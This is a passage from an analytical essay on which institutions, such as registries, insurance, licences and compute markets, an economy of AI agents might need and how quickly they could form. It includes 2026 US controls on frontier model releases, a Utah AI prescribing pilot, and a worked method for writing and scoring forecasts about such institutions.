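**Records of conduct** let strangers trade because anyone who cheats loses future customers. A person with a bad credit history cannot easily take on a new identity, but an agent's owner can delete it and start a fresh copy with no record. The owner can also keep an agent's name and good reputation while switching to a cheaper, worse model. Tomašev and colleagues' signed credentials would make records portable between platforms, but would not by themselves prevent either practice.

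Perfect records are not necessarily best. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay blacklisted for ever. They cite research in which customers all choose the few sellers with long, favourable histories, so newcomers never get a chance. They also cite a model of markets in which traders can tamper with their own records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among traders who stay for a long time, but it can survive among those who stay for a medium time.

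**Insurance** for AI mistakes is already on sale. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors. These losses are hard to insure because copies of the same model may fail together, a risk that Hadfield and Koh raise for the whole economy.

Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of a £10,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or £1 million, and will almost never face more than 140. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £100 million in the other. The average cost is the same, but an insurer with £5 million in reserve could cover the independent losses and would be bankrupted by the simultaneous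 ones. Insurers would therefore want to know which model each customer's agent runs on, so they may need an identity system before they can offer much cover.

**Licences** currently belong to people and firms. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need something similar, with required training and tests, or that they may have to trade only on approved platforms. They leave open whether governments or private bodies should run the system. (Governments have begun to control the release of whole models, but that is a different job from deciding which agents may give legal advice.)

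Testing agents one at a time would miss some problems that arise when they interact. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and evidence of similar effects at German petrol stations after 2017. A licensing body would have to test agents in groups, and the results might change whenever a new model entered the market.

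### Computing power and designed markets

Copying an agent costs almost nothing, but every copy needs computing power to run. Agents already buy computing power in small amounts, and companies rent chips by the hour or reserve them for years. If agents' demand makes prices erratic, companies may want to hedge with futures, as cotton merchants did after the Atlantic telegraph cable opened.

Such contracts need a standard unit, as Chicago's wheat did, because an hour on one chip differs from an hour on another in speed, memory and connections to other chips. The start-up Silicon Data has published an index of rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip since 2025, and a futures contract could use this kind of measure. But chips go out of date within a few years, so an exchange would have to replace its grades much more often than grain merchants did.

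Tomašev and colleagues suggest making some markets fair by giving every user the same amount of a special currency, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The users' agents would spend it on bids for computing power, data and priority. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and an auction offers ten hours of computing and ten priority slots. If one user wants only computing and the other wants only priority, each gets all ten of the hours or slots they want. If both want only computing, the price settles at 20 credits an hour and each gets five hours. In both cases, neither user would prefer the other's bundle, which was Dworkin's test of a fair division.

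Tomašev and colleagues accept that equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at bidding. People without agents would also be left out. They similarly propose "mission economies", whose rewards would steer agents towards public goals such as tackling climate change. They report that human versions of this approach have yet to produce results in many fields.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to limit how far trouble among agents can spread. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe about $1 trillion off share values within minutes. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, might contain such a crash. But they expect an open agent economy to emerge by default, because a company that sealed off its agents would lose business to one that did not.

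Marketplaces for agents are at an early stage. In 2025, Amazon and Google opened online stores where businesses choose AI agents much as they choose other software. Most markets where agents would hire one another exist only as designs. One design, Agent Exchange, described by Tomašev and colleagues, is modeled on the instant auctions that sell advertising space on web pages. Software would turn a user's goal into tasks, and teams of agents would bid for them.

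### Could agents use institutions that people never tried?

Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that history may be a poor guide to the institutions AI agents would need. Markets, firms and auctions suit beings who keep their thoughts private, take years to learn a skill and each remain one person. Engineered agents need not have any of these limits. The historical record covers thousands of institutions, but Gurney and Morstatter treat it as a sample of one because humans ran them all.

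The need for an institution can depend on what its users are able to do. For example, the economist Narayana Kocherlakota showed that a sufficiently complete record of past dealings could replace money. Coins are evidence that a buyer has already supplied something to somebody, and the record would provide the same evidence. People cannot keep such a record in their heads, but AI agents might be able to share one.

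Gurney and Morstatter built a simulation to show that the same technical act, copying an agent, can have several institutional meanings. They ran one scenario under three sets of rules. In it, sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies served eight customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks. The agents had to share four computing slots.

| Treatment of the copy | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | Participants at the end |
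|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent supplier | The copy | The copy | 40 |
| Extra capacity that the original owner licenses out | A temporary worker with no account | The original owner | 24, plus 64 temporary workers |
| A successor that shares the original's commitments | The whole family of copies | Whichever member does the work | 40, including 16 successors |

All 64 tasks succeeded, with the same routes and completion times under each set of rules. The differences between the rules would matter if a job failed. With an independent supplier, the customer could pursue a claim against the copy. With licensed capacity, the worker who owed the job would have no money and might no longer exist. With a successor, any other member of the family could still do the work. The simulation did not test this because no task failed, and Gurney and Morstatter say it shows nothing about efficiency,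 incentives or realism. They looked for a human precedent for the successor rules and found partial matches in company law but no complete one.

This is a good reason to doubt that human history contains every useful form, but a weaker reason to expect new forms soon. Agents still deal with human customers, banks and courts, which have to recognise an arrangement before it can hold property or enforce a debt. Gurney and Morstatter count this outside recognition among an institution's defining features. They also accept that a careful search might keep finding familiar forms, which would suggest that those forms do not depend on human limits.

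### How much is new?

So far the builders have mostly adapted what they knew.

| Function | Arrangement for agents | Older form that it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Trusted Agent Protocol, Agent Pay | Card networks |
| Liability | A-corp | Limited company |
| Small payments | x402 | An unused web code from 1997, plus stablecoins |
| Disputes | Legal Context Protocol | Arbitration clause |
| Records | Signed credentials | Certificates and references |
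| Insurance | Policies for AI errors | Lloyd's policies |

The companies that develop AI are also conventional. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, while OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes governing advanced AI largely through such companies. One or more of them would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. People and governments around the world would buy their shares, and the host government would regulate them but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this.

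Bostrom's main reason is that the laws and habits protecting property are well established and may withstand pressure better than a body created for the purpose. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the company, and rival states could invest instead of racing. He thinks a United Nations project might include more people in principle, but doubts that those who now have power and money would agree to it, or that it could be ready in time.

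Bostrom argues that shareholding could be fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AI and shared it equally among its citizens, 4.2 percent of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. But founders and early investors usually hold a much larger share of a young company than of the stock market as a whole, so the coefficient for an AI company's shares could be higher than 0.96.

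Votes could be even more concentrated. Bostrom's example includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares with one. If founder shares made up 1 percent of the total, they would carry about 91 percent of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that control should ideally be spread widely too.

Bostrom's plan depends most on the host government's promise, because a government gains more by breaking it as the technology becomes more powerful. To deter this, he would write the promise into treaties and place data centres in several countries. The Dutch East India Company's investors also had a written promise, but the States General overrode it in 1612.

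## Could AI shorten the wait for new institutions?

AI could probably shorten the wait, mainly by speeding up the drafting, testing and launching of institutions. In the past, though, getting people to agree usually took longer than those steps. Two American cases did move fast in 2026. The federal government took control over releases of the strongest AI models within weeks, and Utah began to let an AI system write new prescriptions. Both seem to have moved fast mostly because officials already had the legal powers they needed.

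### Is AI a "normal technology"?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the best-known argument that AI will change society at the pace of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades because a new AI method has to become a product, people have to learn to use the product, and then organisations and laws have to change around it.

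In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that the effects would be slow even if AI kept improving rapidly, because a better model does not remove obstacles outside the model. They consider institutional reform the least predictable step, and give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

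The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that ordinary legal methods won't be able to regulate AI if it develops as its builders expect. A car regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but most knowledge about the strongest AI models is held inside a few companies as a trade secret, and no established science predicts how the models will behave. So she wants governments to improve how they make rules before they decide what the rules should be.

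Both sides expect institutions to change slowly, but they disagree about whether AI will spread before institutions are ready. Narayanan and Kapoor treat institutional reform as a prerequisite for using AI effectively. If they are right, slow reform would slow the technology too. Hadfield expects AI agents to start signing contracts before courts can tell whom to hold responsible. The historical record in the earlier sections is closer to Hadfield's view, since British factories spread without company law and American railways without federal rate control. But much depends on whether the law allows an activity by default. If it requires an official's permission first, as with prescribing drugs, a technology has to wait for that permission.

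### Noticing and organising

Davis and North split the delay before a new institution appears into the time taken to notice the problem and organise, invent a solution, choose one, and start it. AI could help people notice problems by searching complaints, court filings and payment records for patterns, but only if they have those records. Nagar and Eaves (2026) observe in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* that the technical information many governments receive may be months or years out of date.

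As a remedy, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national register of the most advanced models in July 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, training data, test methods and known risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model.

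Agents could make organising cheaper. In the earlier cheese example, five farms stood to gain £800,000 from founding an inspection board, but organising it would cost £500,000 and defeating the cheese dealers another £600,000. If agents recruited members and drafted the rules for £100,000, the total cost would fall to £700,000 and the board would form. But the dealers can use agents too. If AI lobbying raised the cost of defeating them to £750,000, the total would be £850,000 and the board would not form.

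Agents might also reduce the free-rider problem by collecting pledges that bind only if enough farmers sign. Some farmers would still hold out, hoping the others reach the threshold without them.

### Inventing and choosing

An AI system can propose a hundred auction rules in an afternoon and test them on simulated traders. In Microsoft's simulated market, for instance, traders tended to take the first offer, a habit that designers of a real marketplace could plan for before opening it. Simulations have limits, though. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on the "normal technology" essay, quotes the essay's argument that new knowledge about society will probably require experiments on people and organisations, and that societies will not and should not let these experiments scale up quickly.

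Inventing a new institution was rarely the slow part of establishing it. Amsterdam could copy Venice's public bank, and Britain's railways borrowed the bankers' method of clearing. Regulating AI may be an exception, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure, for example, how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

Hadfield proposes a "regulatory market", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not make a biological weapon easier to build than existing tools do. It would license several private regulators to turn the outcome into tests and requirements, and every AI company would have to hire one of them. A private regulator could revise a test without waiting for new legislation, and competition would give it a reason to invest in better tests. The closest existing example is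 the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision, but it has no competitors.

Companies would be tempted to hire the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator whose methods missed the government's target would lose its licence, and therefore all its customers. That threat works if the government can tell when a regulator misses the target. The government could count self-driving car accidents, but it might not notice for years that a regulator of biological risk was lax. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. Sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top grades to securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The main agencies kept their official status. Hadfield and Clark first published their plan in 2019, and Hadfield was still proposing it in 2026.

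AI seems likely to help least at the choosing stage. American state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI by mid-2025, according to Hadfield, so there was no shortage of draft rules. AI could summarise public comments or look for compromises, but a legislator who votes for a compromise still has to defend it to voters. The American securities depository, for example, was working by 1969 but took until 1973 to win over enough banks and state legislatures.

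Courts are slow partly by design. They wait for a real dispute, give both sides time to prepare, and allow appeals. A court that ruled in seconds would save time, but losing parties accept rulings partly because someone heard them out.

### Starting

An institution made of software can open within days and change its rules overnight. eBay had seller ratings within six months of its first auction. Trust usually takes longer because people want to see how something performs in ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Easy revision also makes planning harder, because a supplier can't price a contract if the liability rule behind it may change next week.

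Proponents of rapid change think advanced AI could get past such obstacles by adapting to each organisation and solving its own deployment problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out this argument and lists reasons for doubt, including public opposition and resistance from workers. Second Thoughts suggests that firms or countries that ignore the rules might outcompete those that follow them, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws. California soon created a new kind of licence for ride-hailing companies, in 2013, about a year after the first services using ordinary drivers' own cars began there. Governments can act quickly once customers depend on a service, though the new rules tend to fit what the companies already do.

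A rough calculation shows how much the choosing stage matters. The individual figures below are invented, but their total of 25 years is about the median wait in the historical cases.

| Stage | Years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 | 2.5 |
| Organising | 8 | 4 |
| Inventing | 2 | 0.2 |
| Choosing | 7 | 7 |
| Starting | 3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 25 | 14.3 |

AI makes inventing an institution ten times as fast here and starting it five times as fast, but the total wait falls by only 43 percent. Even if every stage except agreement took no time, seven years would remain. Anyone who forecasts a much shorter wait has to explain why people will agree faster.

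### A shorter wait and a wider gap

AI could shorten the wait for new institutions and still leave them further behind its capabilities. Nagar and Eaves cite the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a rule that takes five years to make arrives after 8.6 doublings, when AI can handle tasks about 380 times as long as when work on the rule began. If AI cut the wait to three years but the doubling time fell to three months, the rule would arrive after 12 doublings, when the tasks would be about 4,000 times as long. AI outpaced rulemaking in this way with the European Union's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 with specific uses of AI in mind and legislators had to revise late in the process because of ChatGPT.

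How much this matters depends on how widely people use the new abilities. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) calls AI's adoption unprecedentedly fast and notes that 40 percent of American employees used it at work, twice the share of two years earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Institutions may therefore lag much further behind what AI can do than behind what people do with it.

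Slowing adoption is another way to close the gap. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models when this would be worthwhile, given that an economy can absorb only so much displacement at once. A gradual path beats instant adoption if

*g* < (*C*₁ − *C*₂) / (*B*₁ − *B*₂)

where *g* is the size of the technology's gain, *B* measures how much of that gain people collect over time, and *C* is the cost of adjustment. The subscript 1 stands for instant adoption and 2 for the gradual path. Suppose *B* is 20 for instant and 15 for gradual adoption, and *C* is 100 and 40. The threshold is 60/5, or 12. With *g* at 10, going slowly gives up 50 of gains and saves 60 in costs, so it is better. If better institutions cut the two adjustment costs to 60 and 35, the threshold falls to 5 and instant adoption wins. In this example, good institutions remove the reason to wait.

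Countries will probably not all face the same gap. Nagar and Eaves use the Black Death as an analogy, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The plague made labour scarce across Europe, but only eastern lords managed to hold wages down, so serfdom grew stronger in the east while feudalism weakened in the west. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to make countries' institutions diverge most if it advances quickly and stays concentrated in a few countries. Their claim that the corporation flourished in the Industrial Revolution because nothing else could finance industry is less convincing, since most British factories relied on partnerships and family money.

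### Control over releases of the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. Events then moved quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | The White House postpones an executive order on AI at the last moment |
| 2 June | President Trump signs a nearly identical order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models |
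| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models return |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The White House completes its framework for reviewing models but does not publish it |

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to write a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. The length of this period was negotiated. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14.

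The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as de facto licensing, as does FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the other side of American politics. This seems right, because after Anthropic had to withdraw two models ten days into a voluntary scheme, other developers had good reason to treat requests as mandatory.

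The order came about two months after the Mythos announcement, very fast by historical standards. But AI contributed more to the alarm than to the solution. The president could largely skip the choosing stage because the Commerce Department used existing export controls, the government had to deal with only a few companies, and he did not need a vote. The result is also less of an institution than it looks, because officials have negotiated each release separately. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the policy one of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The Interstate Commerce Commission had published rules for 19 years before it could set railway rates, whereas here the government had the power before there were any public rules.

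The next president could undo the arrangement in a day. President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, lasted from October 2023 to January 2025. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a longer article for his employer, the Center for American Progress, Conner calls on Congress to pass a law with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but worries that a president could secretly give early access to his own party or hold back a rival of a company he favours.

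It is hard to judge the rules while they are secret. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had read the framework and that open-source developers had largely been unable to. In November the government refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it had made after a public-records lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). There is good reason to keep the hacking test itself secret, since attackers could learn from it, but secrecy about which models the rules cover and who gets early access is harder to justify. Under Hadfield's register, by contrast, the law would be public and companies' disclosures would be confidential.

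### An AI prescriber in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Physicians supervise the system closely at first and loosen their supervision in stages. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

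Utah could move quickly because a 2024 law had already created an office that can relax particular rules for a company during a trial, so Nolla did not need the legislature to change the law on prescribing. This is close to what Hadfield means by legal infrastructure. More than two years passed between that law and a new prescription by an AI. The staged supervision also resembles the familiar way junior doctors earn independence.

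The number of patients limits what the pilot can show, and software cannot make patients arrive faster. Suppose physicians check the AI's decisions for the first 100 patients and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be about 3 percent, since at that rate 100 patients in a row would have no error about one time in 20. After 500 patients without a serious error, the same reasoning rules out rates above roughly 0.6 percent. That is probably good enough for acne cream, but physicians would need to check many more patients for a blood thinner, where a mistake can kill.

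The pilot is small and temporary, and officials could end it after one bad case. But it will record how often physicians disagree with the AI, which gives it a better chance of lasting on its merits than a framework that outsiders can't read. Even a complete success would spread slowly, because the other 49 states license their own doctors, set their own rules on who may prescribe, and would still have to be persuaded.

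## How can such a forecast be made and scored?

A forecaster can make the claim "AI will need X" checkable by naming a date, a place and a test, and can then estimate the chance of each thing that has to happen first. The forecast depends heavily on how long new institutions take to form. The chance of seeing one within five years is about 11 percent if the median wait is 30 years, and about 69 percent if it is three years. The sociologist William Ogburn relied on an estimate of this kind of delay in the 1930s, when he led, for the American government, the first large attempt to forecast the social effects of technology.

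### Ogburn and the 33-year delay

Ogburn's 1922 theory of cultural lag holds that the parts of a society depend on one another but change at different speeds. Technology usually changes first, and laws, customs and organisations catch up later. After fast steel machines entered American factories, for example, injured workers had to wait for compensation laws. Ogburn blamed such delays on vested interests, habit and respect for tradition.

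According to Godin's *Innovation Without the Word* (2010), Ogburn used the term "social inventions" for the arrangements that close a lag. His examples included clearing houses, holding companies, passports and basketball. He admitted in 1922 that he could not measure the lags, because societies adjust gradually.

In 1933 Ogburn and S. Colum Gilfillan measured a different delay, from an invention's origin to its readiness for commerce. It ranged from two years to several hundred, with a median of 33. An institutional lag starts only at first commercial use, so it largely comes after this delay.

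Ogburn saw the delay as an opportunity. If an invention needs decades to reach wide use, a government can study it early and prepare for its effects. He tried this out as director of *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a government report published in 1937 that looked 10 to 25 years ahead. Inouye and Süsskind (1977) call it the first modern technology assessment in the title of their study. It ran to 450,000 words, and President Roosevelt took it with him on a weekend cruise, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*

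Ogburn also argued that forecasts are safer when several inventions push an institution in the same direction. Cars and long-distance telephones both let businesses leave the city centre, so a forecast that cities would spread did not depend on either one alone.

### What the 1937 report got right and wrong

The report picked out 13 inventions for planners to study, including television, plastics, synthetic rubber and air conditioning. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary from the time, quotes its passage on how the mechanical cotton picker might affect institutions. Ogburn's committee asked whether surplus workers from the South would flood northern and western cities. It warned that the effect on Black Americans might be catastrophic, that farm tenancy would change, and that the political system of the southern states might change greatly.

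Much of this happened. By about 1970 machines picked almost all American cotton, sharecropping had largely disappeared, and millions of Black southerners had moved to other regions. Economists still disagree about how many of them were displaced by the machine and how many had already left for better wages. Southern politics changed too, but mainly because of the civil rights movement and the federal laws of 1964 and 1965, which nobody could have predicted from the cotton picker alone. The committee also phrased its boldest claims as questions or with the word "may", so it is hard to say what would have counted as a mistake.

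Ogburn expected weak local governments to pass some of their functions to a more capable central government. They did, although the transfer was already under way in 1937.

The list left out nuclear energy and the computer. A reader in 1937 therefore had no reason to expect the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened 20 years later, or the securities depository that computers made practical.

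The committee's forecast for its own kind of work is the easiest to check. It recommended a permanent board that would watch for new inventions and predict their effects. The parent committee became the National Resources Planning Board in 1939, and Congress abolished that in 1943. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, 35 years after the report, and closed it in 1995. The need was real, but the office that eventually met it took a different form from the proposed board.

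### The record of technology forecasts

Most forecasters of that period did no better. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Specialists were no more accurate about their own field than other people were. This is a reason to average many opinions on AI institutions instead of relying on the most distinguished AI researcher.

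Albright (2002) scored 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communication were correct, because costs there were already falling steadily. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore, who concluded that most of the machines forecast for 2018 in a 1968 book had arrived, and that most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated".

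So a forecaster can often extend a trend in cost or performance but does worse at predicting what people will do with the result. Ogburn himself did well when he extended a trend. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, Otis Dudley Duncan's 1959 appreciation, Ogburn expected average American family income to double in real terms between 1950 and 2000. It more than doubled.

### Writing the question

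An example is the claim that AI agents will need a registry so that anyone dealing with an agent can find out who is responsible for it. One way to make this claim checkable is to ask the following question.

*On 31 December 2031, will the United States federal government, the European Union or the United Kingdom be running a register, created by law, that lists at least 10,000 individual AI agents and names a person or company responsible for each?*

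The chance would be much higher if any American state counted, because there are 50 and a few, such as Wyoming and Utah, tend to pass laws on new technology early. The threshold of 10,000 rules out a pilot that hardly anybody uses.

The forecaster should also decide in advance which borderline cases count. Visa's and Mastercard's systems would not, because they are private. The register that Hadfield and her colleagues proposed in 2023 would not count either, since it lists models. The European Union's planned database of high-risk AI systems would also be excluded, because it lists products and not each agent that runs on them. A company register would count if it added a compulsory entry for every agent a company uses. Without such decisions, people could argue over the result, as they still can about the 1990s forecasts that middlemen would vanish.

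Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The researchers' combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116, though the two questions look nearly the same. The survey asked about what AI can do, which is easier to define than an institution.

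### Multiplying the steps

As before, a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps, but adds a step for substitutes. The figures below are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Chance | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The problem grows: many agents make contracts with strangers who cannot tell who is responsible | 85% | Companies are already building agents that buy and negotiate |
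| No functional substitute absorbs it | 35% | Card networks, marketplaces and ordinary company law may be good enough |
| Someone organises a new institution in time | 25% | Five years is short, and legislators would have to agree |
| It takes the named form, a public register of agents | 50% | It might instead be a licence, an insurance rule or a new kind of company |

Multiplying them gives 0.85 × 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 3.7 percent.

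Gilfillan made the case for the second step in 1945, when he wrote that an invention's effect is the difference between what people did with it and what they would have done with its substitutes. Ogburn applied the same idea in 1947 to a machine that would receive a newspaper by radio and print it at home, one of the 13 inventions on his list. In a passage reprinted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he pointed out that farmers had the most to gain from it because their papers arrived late. But a mailed paper was cheap, radio news was cheaper still, and many farms had no electricity; the machine never caught on.

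Multiplying steps in this way can mislead, because anyone can make an event look unlikely by cutting it into enough stages and giving each a moderate chance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. When forecasters estimate a later step, they often fail to assume that the earlier ones have happened, which would usually raise the estimate. They also forget that the event can happen by another route.

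The second mistake is easy to correct here. A government might build the register even if card networks were coping, perhaps after one frightening fraud. If the chance of that is 3 percent, this route adds about 1.7 points, because the chance that the problem grows and a substitute absorbs it is 0.85 × 0.65, or about 55 percent. If the problem never grows, a 1 percent chance of a register adds another 0.15 points. The correction raises the forecast by half, to about 5.5 percent, so the register remains unlikely.

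### How much the wait matters

The third step depends on the time institutions need to form. The simplest model gives a missing institution the same chance of arriving every year. If the median wait is *m* years, half of the missing institutions arrive in the first *m* years, half of the rest in the next *m*, and so on. The chance that one arrives within *t* years is then

1 − (1/2)^(*t*/*m*)

When *t* is five years, the median wait changes the registry forecast as follows, with the other three steps unchanged and the extra routes ignored.

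| Median wait | Chance in any one year | Chance within five years | Registry forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 25 years | 2.7% | 13% | 1.9% |
| 12 years | 5.6% | 25% | 3.7% |
| 3 years | 20.6% | 69% | 10.2% |

The historical table has a median of about 25 years, so the 25 percent in the worked example already assumes that institutions will move about twice as fast as they used to. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up institutions tenfold would use the last row. Even then, the registry has only about a one in ten chance, because speed does not help if card networks solve the problem first.

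A constant yearly chance is a poor assumption for some institutions. eBay could add seller ratings in a few months, while a legislature has to draft a law, pass it and pay for an office. If an institution could not open in the first two years, only three years would remain, and the 11 percent in the first row would fall to about 7 percent.

The answer also depends on whether the question asks about a first version or wide use. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that new technologies now reach other countries sooner but may take longer to spread widely through a population. Something similar could happen with institutions. Software might let a registry open quickly, but the registry could then stay nearly empty for years, which is another reason to set a threshold such as 10,000 entries.

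Most people are unsure whether past waiting times for new institutions still apply. Suppose a forecaster thinks a median wait of 30 years and a median wait of three years are equally likely. The chance that the institution appears within five years is the average of 11 and 69 percent, or 40 percent. If it doesn't appear in that time, she should shift towards the slow view, because that outcome has an 89 percent chance if the median is 30 years and only 31 percent if it is three. Her confidence in the slow view rises from 50 to 74 percent, and her forecast for the following five years falls from 40 to 26 percent. She can therefore learn from a wrong forecast, provided she wrote down her reasons.

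### Why the function is easier to forecast than the form, and the form than the date

Many arrangements can supply one function, and a forecast of the function is correct if any of them does. In the worked example, if the problem has grown, there is a 65 percent chance that an existing arrangement absorbs it and about a 9 percent chance that a new institution does so by 2031, which makes the chance that the function is supplied roughly 74 percent. The chance for the named register is only about 4 percent.

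The form an institution takes depends on who already owns what and who can charge for the service. A careful forecaster can find this out, as anyone could have found out who owned the telegraph wires. The date it appears depends on how much opponents spend, when a crisis comes and who wins an election. Davis and North's model could explain why government arrangements take longer but could not predict how long. Ogburn similarly wrote that it is sometimes easy to identify the direction in which an invention pushes society, but hard to say whether the push will be significant or negligible.

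Dropping the date from a forecast raises its probability more than dropping the institution's form. Suppose that a new institution has an 80 percent chance of eventually forming if no substitute absorbs the problem. The named register then has a 14 percent chance of ever appearing, compared with 4 percent by 2031. Allowing any new form by 2031 raises the 4 percent to only 9. But nobody can ever mark an undated forecast as wrong, so it is better to give several dates, such as 2031, 2041 and 2056, each with its own probability.

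### Scoring

The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A 5 percent forecast that the register will exist in 2031 scores 0.0025 if it does not exist and 0.9025 if it does. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

One result is weak evidence of who forecasts well, so forecasters should answer the same kind of question about many proposed institutions. Imagine 20 of them, for payments, disputes, insurance, licences and so on, with a sceptic who gives each a 5 percent chance and an optimist who gives each 30 percent. If one is created by the deadline, the sceptic's average Brier score is 0.05 and the optimist's is 0.11, where lower is better. If six are created, the sceptic averages 0.27 and the optimist 0.21. The score penalises excessive doubt as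 well as excessive confidence. The 20 questions must come from a list drawn up now, because a list made in 2031 would leave out proposals that had been forgotten.

The full forecast takes five years to score, but each step can be tested sooner with its own question. The first question is whether, by the end of 2028, a court in one of the three places will have had to decide whom an AI agent was acting for, which tests whether the problem is growing. The second is whether card networks will still carry most of what agents spend at that date, which partly tests the substitute. The third is whether a legislature will have voted by then on a bill to create a register, which tests the organising. A forecaster who gets the first right and the second wrong knows to revise the estimate for the substitute.

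### Can AI make these forecasts?

AI systems have become about as good as skilled people at some kinds of forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question in the summer, which chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the true outcome a probability about 22 percent higher than the bots did, and a lead of 0.26 means about a quarter of one percent higher.

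Four of the ten professional forecasters still beat every individual bot, but professionals now hold six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) also reports that AI probably now matches people with an outstanding forecasting record on a benchmark that compares the two. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, which include most questions about institutions, but he reversed this view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026). He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the contest results support his new view.

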